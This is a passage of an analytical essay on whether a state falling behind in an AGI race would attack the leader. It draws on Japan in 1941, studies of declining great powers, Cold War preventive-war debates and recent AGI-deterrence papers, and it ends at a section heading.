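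The planning of August 1941 fits Snyder's account well. The army wanted to attack Malaya first and the Philippines later, which might have delayed war with the United States. The navy wanted to attack the Philippines first. Morton says they chose to attack both at once because it was the only plan that reconciled the two services. The navy had a sound military reason for its preference, since American forces in the Philippines could have cut Japan's supply line. But the army had no war plan of its own against the United States and regarded such a war as the navy's business. The navy had justified its budget for decades by the American threat and would have found it hard to admit that it could not win.

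Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) puts more weight on leaders' evasion of responsibility. In her account, many leaders privately doubted that Japan could win but left it to others to say so, and each deadline they accepted made the next step harder to refuse. The ambiguous wording of the 6 September decision, the navy minister's silence in October and Tsukada's remark that nobody would take responsibility all support her account. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a companion to the Japanese officers' history, also supports it. It describes Japan's policy before the embargo as resting on "vague war strategy" with no definite plan for total war.

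Sagan and Hotta disagree mainly about whether a more candid government would have decided differently. Tojo's October review comes closest to testing this. It began with a clean slate and ended with almost the same policy, which favours Sagan. But the army could still veto leaving China, so the review never seriously considered the concession most likely to restore Japan's oil supply. Snyder and Hotta best explain how the choice narrowed to war or submission, and Sagan and Copeland explain why leaders who saw only those two options chose war when they did.

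A lagging state's institutions would therefore matter as well as its position. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and no general could bring down a government as Tojo did, so China is less likely to drift into war through bargaining between the services. But under one dominant ruler, officials with figures like Suzuki's or doubts like Kaya's may not dare to present them.

### How far the comparison goes

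Japan's position in 1941 most resembles the AGI race in that its window for action was closing. Its leaders expected to become much weaker within three years, like the laggard that goes to war in the earlier illustration. But they could forecast their decline from a published American shipbuilding programme, and a state behind in AGI could not make such a forecast with any confidence. Also, not every trend is against China, the state most likely to fall behind. Its stock of warheads is growing, whereas Japan's share of naval strength was about to fall by more than half.

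Washington's demands also resemble what a state falling behind in AGI might fear. The United States demanded that Japan give up its gains in China and, in effect, remain dependent on American trade. It did not threaten to conquer Japan, but Tojo and Hara described the demands as a threat to Japan's rank and even its existence.

Japan's hope of a limited war is also a warning to a state falling behind in AGI. Japan's leaders thought the Americans did not care enough about Asia to fight to the end. That was a reasonable guess before 7 December, but the attack united a divided country behind total war. A state that bombed the AGI leader's data centres could make the same mistake. American officials also misjudged Japan, assuming it would not start a war it was bound to lose.

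The greatest difference is that Japan had no nuclear weapons. It could not hit American cities, so the United States could demand its surrender at little risk to Americans at home. A nuclear-armed Japan would have been much harder to threaten, and Roosevelt might have watched the officials who stopped the oil more closely. Japan's leaders also feared that a fleet without fuel would leave them defenceless. Missiles in silos don't need imported oil, so Kaya's advice to wait would be much safer for a nuclear-armed state that had fallen behind.

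Nuclear weapons also mean that a failed gamble could bring disaster much sooner. The men who voted for war on 1 December could tell themselves that disaster was at least two years away and that their situation might improve before then. In a nuclear war, the leaders of the lagging state could lose their largest cities within an hour, before the other side had time to tire of fighting.

The embargo was also far more sudden than the decline that a state falling behind in AGI would probably face. American industry dwarfed Japan's throughout the 1930s, but Japan did not attack the United States until 1941, less than five months after the oil stopped. One case can't prove much, and Japan was busy attacking China in those years, but this suggests that leaders will tolerate being weaker for a long time and become dangerous when they are about to lose something vital. For a nuclear-armed state falling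 behind in AGI, that vital thing would be its ability to retaliate.

Finally, Japan was already at war in China, and withdrawing would have meant telling the army and the public that 180,000 men had died for nothing. China has no such war today. Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022, is closer to Japan's position because its rulers would also have to justify heavy losses if they gave up what they had seized.

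### The oil embargo and chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and several commentators compared this to 1941. "Chips is like oil back then," the investor Ray Dalio said, according to Fortune (2023). The Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* made a similar comparison but defended the controls as necessary. The Indian outlet ThePrint said the sanctions condemned China to be a second-rate power, which is close to what Tojo feared for Japan.

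Historians of the period also see some similarities. *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, a ChinaTalk interview with Michael Barnhart, who wrote a book on Japan's search for economic security, describes themes common to both periods, including a drive for self-reliance, poor intelligence and officials fighting over how to apply sanctions, as when Acheson refused every licence. A president who thinks he can tighten or loosen chip controls may find, as Roosevelt did, that his officials have gone further than he intended.

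One could reply that the controls are a response to China's own conduct. BloombergQuint's *Japan's Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump's Huawei Ban* cites Chinese observers who say that American policy changed because China changed under Xi Jinping, much as the embargo followed Japan's conquests. This matters for assigning blame, but it does little to show that the controls are safe, because Japan's leaders had also brought the embargo on themselves and still went to war.

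A better reply is that oil is gone once a ship burns it, while a chip works for years, so cutting off new chips slows China down without stopping its existing computers. *The End of Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how buyers could use older chips when the United States tried to restrict fast processors in the early 2000s, and how China tried harder to build its own industry. Substitution is more expensive for training large AI models, which need enormous numbers of chips, but Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the frontier. In 1941, Japan could replace American oil only by conquest.

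China can also retaliate without fighting. Japan's main export to the United States was silk, which Americans could do without, whereas China can offer minerals that American manufacturers need in return for chips. China has so far responded to four years of tightening controls with countermeasures and negotiations, while Japan attacked within months.

Rented AI could become a closer parallel to oil than chips are. If a lagging state's factories, hospitals and banks came to depend on AI systems running in the leader's data centres, the leader could switch them off within hours, and the lagging state would have no stockpile to draw on while its government decided what to do.

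## What declining great powers have done

Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 partly because they expected to grow weaker, but one case cannot show how often declining states fight. Political scientists who have compared many cases disagree even about whether the rising or the declining state usually attacks.

### Does the rising state start the war, or the declining one?

A. F. K. Organski set out power-transition theory in his textbook *World Politics* (1958). He pictured the world's states as a pyramid with a dominant state at the top, which has largely shaped the rules of trade and diplomacy and benefits from them. Some of the great powers below it are content with those rules and others are not. While the dominant state is far ahead, a dissatisfied rival has no hope of winning a war, so there is peace. War becomes likely when such a rival has grown almost as strong, and Organski expected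 the rival to attack while it was still slightly weaker.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by national output, took the strongest states in each period of roughly twenty years since 1860, and compared them in 20 pairs. In ten pairs neither state overtook the other, and none fought a major war. In the other ten, one state overtook the other, and five fought. The support for the theory is weaker than these counts suggest, because the two world wars account for several of the five, so the pairs are not independent tests. The result also shows only that major wars tend to come when one state overtakes another, not which of them wanted the war.

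Copeland expects the declining state to attack, and argues that a rising state has good reason to wait because its odds improve every year. One of his main cases is Germany in 1914. In 1912 Russia had begun its "Big Program", an expansion of its armed forces due to finish in 1917. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Germany should fight while it could still win. On 7 July, during the crisis over the murder of the Austrian archduke, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg talked gloomily with an aide about how fast Russia's army was growing. Copeland argues that German leaders then deliberately steered the crisis into war. The historian Zelikow (2019) disagrees in *Decline or Renewal?*. He thinks Bethmann was trying, not very thoughtfully, to support an ally, although fear of Russia did affect how the crisis developed.

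The two theories lead to opposite forecasts for an AGI race. China's economy has been closing in on America's for four decades, which Organski would see as the dangerous pattern. If AGI widened the gap again, he would expect the risk of war to fall, because China would no longer have a chance of winning. Copeland would expect the greatest danger when Chinese leaders first concluded that the gap was going to widen. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Michael Beckley similarly argues that rising states have lashed out when they realised they would not catch their rivals without drastic action. His examples include Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

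Graham Allison popularised the subject in *Destined for War* (2017). He found 16 cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. He calls this pattern the "Thucydides Trap". Defense One (2018) summarises it as a declining country fearing its challenger so much that it chooses to fight.

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found little support for the main predictions of power-transition theory. Hardly any state has ever been strong enough to run the international system for its own benefit for long, so there has seldom been a dominant state to overthrow. Transitions are rare, seldom come from differences in economic growth, and have mostly been peaceful. Wars between rising and dominant states are also infrequent, and neither side has fought them mainly to defend or change the international order. Lebow and Valentino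 think wars cause transitions more often than the reverse. The Second World War, for instance, left the United States and the Soviet Union as the leading powers by wrecking Germany and Japan and exhausting Britain.

Their criticism weakens Organski's theory more than Copeland's, which doesn't require a dominant state or a dispute over the international order. But it also leaves very few transitions to study, so their finding that most were peaceful rests on a small number of cases. Xinru Ma and David Kang point out in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024) that nearly all the cases scholars use are European and later than the 1820s. They think this has led people to expect too much war from shifts in power, including in Asia.

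### Counting declines instead of wars

In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) looked for every time since 1870 that a great power dropped a place in the ranking of national economies for at least five years, and found 18. This avoids the bias of starting from wars and looking back for a decline, which will usually find one but miss the declining states that kept the peace.

Most declining great powers retrenched, cutting their commitments to fit their shrinking means. They gave up risky positions, left more of the burden to allies and held down military spending. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center policy brief, finds that they did so in 11 to 15 of 18 cases (61 to 83 percent). War broke out close to the power transition in one to four cases (6 to 22 percent). Over five years, declining states cut their military personnel by 0.8 percent on average, while other great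 powers added 2.1 percent. Declining states' military budgets grew by 2.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for other great powers. They were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to retrench.

Retrenchment sometimes worked. Six of the 15 states that may have retrenched regained their old rank, while none of the other three did. With only three states in the second group, this is weak evidence that retrenchment helped. If retrenchment had made no difference and every state had a 40 percent chance of recovering, there would still have been about a one in five chance that none of the three recovered.

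In the University of Notre Dame's *Joseph Parent on What Happens When Great Powers Decline*, Parent says that decline "is one of the biggest causes of peace", because weakening states know that a war they started would end badly for them. *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), which he wrote with MacDonald, argues against the political scientist Robert Gilpin's earlier view that preventive war is the "first and most attractive response" to decline.

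Zelikow agrees with MacDonald and Parent's conclusion but not with their data. Their book has 16 cases instead of 18, and none is American or Chinese. Because they rank countries by GDP, they leave out Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared a Russian army that did not yet exist. They also leave out China during the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, when tens of millions starved and the government became more aggressive, breaking with Moscow and attacking India. After the Cultural Revolution, China instead retrenched and made friends with the United States. Thompson, Haynes and colleagues (2012), in *Decline and Retrenchment*, had already argued over how to measure decline, and MacDonald and Parent defended GDP as an objective figure that works for every country and period. Zelikow would rather collect moments when leaders believed they were declining, since leaders act on their beliefs. He expects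 a list three times as long would still show constructive retrenchment.

His criticism matters for AGI because a state that fell behind might see no change in its GDP rank for years. Its leaders would be reacting to forecasts, as Germany's did.

Retrenchment also depends on how the stronger state uses its advantage. Joshua Shifrinson's *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018), as summarised in The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post-Trump* (2019), argues that a rising state preys less on a declining one that can still do it serious harm. If he is right, an AGI leader should treat a laggard with a secure nuclear arsenal more gently than one whose missiles it can find, and the laggard would then have less reason to gamble on escalation.

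### Britain gives way to the United States

The American economy passed Britain's in the early 1870s and was more than twice as large by 1913. The two countries had fought in 1812–15 and come close to fighting during the American Civil War, but Britain let the United States overtake it without going to war.

In 1895 President Grover Cleveland took Venezuela's side in a dispute over its border with British Guiana. He told Congress that the United States would work out the correct line itself and resist any British claim beyond it. Britain had refused to submit the whole dispute to arbitration, but within weeks it began to give way. The arbitrators eventually awarded Britain most of the land. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to a say over any Central American canal, leaving the United States free to build and fortify one alone. Two years later a British judge sided with the Americans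 against Canada over the Alaskan border. The Royal Navy then brought home most of its ships from the Caribbean and the North American coast.

In 1902 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote that America was bound to forge ahead and that nothing could restore equality. He thought Britain could have cut the United States down to a manageable size by intervening in the Civil War, but that a nation does not get "two such chances". This is the reasoning behind preventive war, though Salisbury applied it only to the past. In *Power transition in process*, Duan suggests that dominant states miss such chances because they find it hard to tell early on which country will become the challenger, especially if that country is careful not to offend them.

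Britain could safely give way because the Americans wanted nothing it needed to survive. Germany, which began building a battle fleet across the North Sea in 1898, was a greater danger. Canada would have been nearly impossible to defend, and British investors had a great deal of money in American railways. Kori Schake argues in *Safe Passage* (2017) that the two countries had also come to see each other as politically alike, which made American power less frightening. China and the United States have plenty of trade to lose, but they don't see each other as politically alike, and neither faces a third country that worries it more.

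Accommodation later required larger concessions from Britain, which by then had nuclear weapons and a much weaker economy. In 1956 it invaded Egypt with France and Israel to take back the Suez Canal. Washington refused to help support the pound until British troops left, and they were gone by Christmas. Britain had tested its first atomic bomb four years earlier, but this gave it no leverage over an ally whose loans it needed.

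### The American debate over preventive war

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and its officials knew that its monopoly would end. Gentile, in an article on American planning between 1945 and 1950, finds that the idea of striking an enemy before it could attack American cities from the air became widespread. Leaders tended to advocate this idea cryptically because Americans were proud of never striking first.

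American calls for preventive war became more open after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), by Marc Trachtenberg, reconstructs the argument for such a war, and its title refers to the shrinking American lead. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned him. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

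President Truman's advisers had already rejected the idea that spring, partly because they doubted it would work. A military committee had concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe.

By 1953 that objection was weaker. The United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had a little over 100, and it had tested a hydrogen bomb. In September President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the arms race went on without limit, Americans might have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. But he also told a group of officers that victory would leave them responsible for a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government. At the end of 1954 his administration formally rejected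 preventive war. Trachtenberg argues that the shifting balance still affected American policy, making American leaders cautious in the winter of 1950–51, when they felt weak, and more willing to risk a wider war in Korea two years later.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from catching up, even though it was very well placed to fight. This is good evidence for the view that a declining state will accept its decline, since a state behind in AGI would be attacking a stronger country that could already destroy its cities. But Americans expected to remain rich and secure even after the Soviet Union caught up, so they had much less reason to fight than a government that expected to be dominated.

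### Striking China's nuclear programme

American leaders considered preventive force again when China was close to building a bomb. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified records to show that President Kennedy took the idea seriously. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable".

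The first idea was to act against China's nuclear programme with Moscow, which was quarrelling with Beijing. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to ask Khrushchev whether he would take action himself or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because those who lacked them shouted the loudest.

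The administration then considered acting without him. General Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men as far inland as Baotou would be shot down, and said he did not want to repeat the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. In December the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a plan for conventional air strikes, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

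Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did more than anyone to change the discussion about attacking China's nuclear programme. He argued that a few Chinese bombs would not alter the balance of power in Asia. Beijing would stay cautious because American weapons could reach China but Chinese ones could not reach America. An attack, he thought, would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. China would then rebuild underground behind better air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let the Chinese test go ahead, and it took place on 16 October.

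A raid might not have delayed the test for long, because American intelligence was wrong about how China was making its bomb. Analysts expected a plutonium weapon and focused on a supposed reactor at Baotou, which was actually a plant that made nuclear fuel components. The first bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou. Robert Johnson's study had described the Lanzhou plant as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, although it had already produced suitable uranium by the middle of January 1964. Someone planning to sabotage a rival's AI programme could make the same mistake, since outsiders cannot easily tell which data centre holds a company's most important work.

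The American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme also shows how much a state's response to decline depends on how much harm it expects. Between 1963 and 1964 the programme moved steadily closer to a bomb, but American officials became less willing to attack it because they had come to think they could tolerate a nuclear-armed China.

### Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba

Khrushchev had boasted for years about Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was well ahead. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later put the American advantage in strategic warheads at about 17 to one. Hundreds more American missiles were due to enter service over the next few years.

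The Soviet Union had plenty of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. In May 1962 Khrushchev persuaded his colleagues to ship some of them secretly to Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. This would roughly double the number of Soviet missiles able to reach American cities, much sooner and more cheaply than building long-range ones. In his memoirs he gave two reasons, the balance of power and the defence of Cuba against an American invasion. Historians still argue over which mattered more. Defending Cuba might not have required missiles that could reach Washington, and the Soviet force on the island also had short-range nuclear weapons that suited the purpose better.

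Khrushchev meant to announce the missiles in November, when they were ready, and expected Kennedy to put up with them, as the Soviet Union put up with American missiles in Turkey. He did not set out to frighten Kennedy with a rising risk of war in the way that Schelling described. But an American spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October. Most of the danger came afterwards, and much of it was outside anyone's control. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day American ships dropped small warning charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo, and its captain reportedly considered using it.

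Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to strike the United States with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded Cuba. Khrushchev refused, and on 28 October announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy also had reasons to settle, despite his 17-to-one nuclear advantage. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war has believed the country could safely dominate such a conflict.

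The Cuban missile crisis is the clearest example of a nuclear-armed state gambling because it was behind. Khrushchev took an enormous risk to narrow a gap that did not threaten his country with conquest, which suggests that a state may gamble even when it is not desperate. But he misjudged the danger at the start, and he backed down within a week of Kennedy making the crisis public. The following year his government warned the Chinese communists, who thought him too timid, that the atomic bomb "does not respect the class principle", according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*. The Soviet Union then spent the rest of the decade building long-range missiles and had about as many as the United States by 1970. It closed the gap with a technology it already had, and a state that fell behind in AGI could do the same only if it still had access to the chips and methods it needed.

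### Why Soviet leaders did not gamble in the 1980s

Twenty years later the Soviet Union was falling behind again, this time in computing. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that modern arms depended on computers and that the Soviet Union could not catch up without an economic revolution. Soviet leaders did not try to stop the decline by force, for several reasons. They had around 40,000 nuclear warheads by 1986, so they did not risk invasion by falling behind. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, blamed the Soviet economic system, which a confrontation with Washington could not repair. He thought he could reform it if he spent less on arms and improved relations with the West. Growth had also been slowing for about two decades, so there was no single moment when fighting looked better than waiting. When the decline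 became a collapse in 1989–91, the danger to the regime came from its own republics and citizens. The hardliners who gambled on force in August 1991 sent tanks into Moscow and gave up after three days. Lemke (1997), in *The Continuation of History*, interprets the end of the Cold War through power-transition theory and thinks the prospect of major war fell sharply, as Organski would expect when a challenger drops back.

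### How much can so few cases show?

Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, describes a tension between historians, who are comfortable with uncertainty and with events that don't generalise, and policymakers, who want lessons. He calls the study of nuclear weapons the history of something that never happened. Nobody can be sure why a war didn't happen, or how close it came to happening.

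There are also too few cases to estimate the risk of war precisely. If four of MacDonald and Parent's 18 declines led to war, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true risk runs from 6 to 48 percent, assuming the cases are independent. If only one did, the risk could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to 27 percent. Most of the states in their list had no nuclear weapons, so there is even less evidence about nuclear-armed states. One could count five cases: the United States in 1949–54 and 1963–64, Britain in 1956, and the Soviet Union in 1962 and the 1980s. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 59 percent chance that all five ended without one.

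The cases show that declining states often have better choices than war, and usually take them. They are much less useful for judging a very fast decline. Between 1870 and 1913 the American economy went from about the size of Britain's to 2.3 times as large by growing about two percentage points faster each year. If an AGI leader's economy grew by 20 percent a year and the laggard's by 5 percent (both invented figures), the same change would take a little over six years.

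MacDonald and Parent found that the faster a state declined, the more deeply it retrenched, which seems to favour acceptance. The commitment problem suggests instead that a sudden fall makes a state more likely to fight. Both could be true if all the declines in their data were slow enough for the stronger state to keep offering terms that were better than war, as in the six-year decline in the earlier illustration. Among declines that slow, a faster fall would make a government cut back more, but there is hardly any evidence about declines too fast for such offers.

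Russia in the 1990s is the closest to an exception. Its economy shrank by about two fifths in less than a decade, while it kept thousands of nuclear weapons. NATO took in three of its former allies in March 1999 and started bombing Yugoslavia less than two weeks later. Moscow protested, and its boldest military response was to send about 200 soldiers to occupy an airport in Kosovo before NATO troops arrived. Russia invaded its neighbours only after its economy and army had recovered, in Georgia in 2008 and in Ukraine from 2014. This fits Zelikow's suggestion that great powers can be more dangerous when they recover than when they decline. But Russia declined because its own economy and state broke down, so Moscow could not have stopped the decline by attacking a foreign programme. A government falling behind in AGI would have an obvious target in the leader's data centres.

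## What studies of the AGI race say about the state that falls behind

Since late 2024, researchers have asked directly whether a state losing the AI race would attack the leader's programme. They have no real case to study, so they argue from assumptions, estimate probabilities by judgement, or watch people and AI models play out a simulated crisis. Most write about superintelligence because they think it could defeat nuclear retaliation. Their forecasts therefore apply best to a lagging state that expects to lose its secure second strike.

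### The case that the laggard will act

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect great powers to see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and to prevent it with cyberattacks or, if necessary, with force. Separately, they argue that governments should make the threat of such attacks more stable, because it gives every state a reason to develop AI slowly.

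If MAIM worked perfectly, the leader would hold back for fear of sabotage and no state would attack. An outsider would see the same peace if the lagging state had accepted its decline, so peace alone would not show which had happened.

Critics soon replied, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) and researchers at RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered them later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

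Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already reached a similar forecast by another route in *The Manhattan Trap*, whose title refers to proposals for an American AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring military dominance, and that governments understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. Without claiming that the first is true, they ask what a rival government would do if both were.

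Such a government would see the American project as a mortal danger. It would have to act before superintelligence existed, while its own missiles still protected it. Katzke and Futerman concede that full American nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as losing the race. But the attacker might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war, since Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. If the strike could eliminate the American lead, the attacker might prefer the remaining risk to permanent insecurity. They add that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. The stability–instability paradox, which usually favours the AGI leader, would then help the state that is behind.

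The state that falls behind could also find evidence of hostile intentions in public statements. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". For the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 is the year the Soviet Union and its ruling party collapsed.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. In the first, its rivals have not noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. In the second, it hides its project, but the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. In the third, China thinks its own chances of winning are good enough not to risk an attack. The third is closest to the present, but it requires a race so close that the United States would have no spare time to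 make its AI safe. Better security against theft would not solve the problem, because it would take away China's peaceful way of keeping up.

All of this depends on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear retaliation. If Fearon is right that it could not, the state that falls behind has no reason to strike. Katzke and Futerman accept that an advantage is not decisive if deterrence still works.

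They think the two states could still agree to hold back, because each would prefer restraint if it trusted the other to do the same. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. That threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. The payoffs are also the same for both states, which suits two equal competitors better than a leader and a laggard. A laggard that is far behind gains little by cheating, while the leader might gain a lot.

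### Putting numbers on the argument

The most explicit estimate is in Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. He assumes that the United States leads and China falls behind, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI. He breaks the MAIM argument into three premises and gives his confidence in each.

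1. China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent). By this he means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would stop being a great power.
2. If so, China will attack the American programme and set it back by at least six months (about 60 percent). The responses he considers run from cyberattack to nuclear use, and he thinks the more violent ones are much less likely.
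3. If both of these are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely through espionage, so it is more likely to see the danger in time. But he thinks a leap within weeks might surprise Beijing, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. Progress over months or years would give China both a reason and the time to act. China might also be caught unprepared because more influential people there than in the United States doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

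In considering whether China would attack, he weighs its determination to protect its sovereignty against its fear of retaliation. He also points out that a decisive advantage would let the United States get its way, but with some losses of its own, which might be large enough to make it leave China alone. American leaders might treat Chinese threats as a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, or they might refuse to look weak. They would find it easier to back down if China offered to limit its own AI development too.

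Multiplying the three estimates gives 25 percent. They also imply the probabilities of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not set the United States back by six months | 28% |
| China sets the United States back, and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China sets the United States back, and the United States presses on | 17% |

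Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance should be 42 percent, because the second premise already requires a six-month delay. The 25 percent is the chance that this delay happens and the United States then gives way. The 42 percent figure is more relevant to whether a lagging state would gamble, but cyberattacks and covert sabotage probably account for most of it. Delaney does not estimate how often the last outcome in the table would lead to nuclear war.

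His figures also leave out threats that work without an attack. If Washington slowed down because it expected an attack, China would not need to attack, so the second premise would be false even though the threat had worked.

Delaney calls his premises "largely independent", although he also says that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. He can multiply his estimates even if the premises are not independent, because each estimate assumes that the earlier premises hold. But he has to account for the connection between the premises when he chooses the 60 percent figures.

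Suppose half of all possible American governments would back down after an attack 90 percent of the time, and the other half only 30 percent. On average they back down 60 percent of the time. If China cannot tell them apart, the probabilities in the table stay the same. If it can, it might attack the softer kind 80 percent of the time and the tougher kind 40 percent. It would still attack 60 percent of the time on average, but the United States would now back down after 70 percent of attacks. The chance that China gets its way rises from 25 to 29 percent, and the chance that the United States presses on falls from 17 to 13 percent.

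The 60 percent estimate for the third premise may also be too high. If governments willing to concede do so early, as Downes and Glaser argued, an American government that had ignored years of Chinese warnings would be among the least likely to yield. Lowering all three estimates by ten percentage points reduces the combined probability from 25 percent to 15, and raising them by ten increases it to 39.

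### The case for restraint

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This makes sense because a state with a monopoly has the stronger forces and knows from experience what AGI can do. A state that has fallen behind would be attacking a stronger country to stop something that might not work.

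American restraint towards the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes is encouraging because the United States was trying to keep a lead, and Burdette and Demelash consider such cases more dangerous. But their finding also means that a laggard might be in danger when it is about to catch up.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war. They argue that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still only theoretical, and that an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

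Even so, they think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. The example supports the distinction between preventive war and brinkmanship, but it is an imperfect match for a state that is falling behind, because the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union.

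It is also unclear whether China thinks it is in a race. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that Americans have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a tool for industry, a lag of some months will not look fatal to them. In September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Chinese leaders could come to see a lag as fatal if American officials keep telling them it is.

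A state that is behind can also hope to copy the leader's advances quickly. Delaney argues that if progress is slow, or if China can keep stealing American models, there may never be a lead large enough to justify an attack. His main reservation is that China might lack the computing power to keep up even if it had the same models.

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three ways the leader could discourage an attack: protecting AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive through openness or shared technology. Retaliation is hard to threaten convincingly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

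These approaches can undermine each other. Hiding and hardening facilities makes them harder to attack, but it prevents a rival from seeing how far the leader has got. Delaney points out that someone who wants MAIM to work should therefore avoid the highest level of security, so that rivals can watch and, if necessary, interfere quietly instead of by force. Mazarr's plan to hide and harden American data centres would make both harder for rivals to do.

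Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would end that uncertainty sooner. That would help if the lagging state's fears were mistaken. If they were justified, though, a faster race might give it more reason to fight, because the commitment problem is worst when power shifts quickly.

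The studies that expect restraint consider a deliberate decision in peacetime, but a state that would never start a war over data centres might still attack them during a war over something else. Delaney notes that striking American AI facilities would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war, partly because of the island's chip factories.

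A government that refuses to accept its decline could also try to catch up without threatening anyone, by skipping safety tests and giving its AI systems more freedom. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. If they are right, a state that is very cautious about nuclear escalation could still take reckless risks with AI.

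### Games played by people

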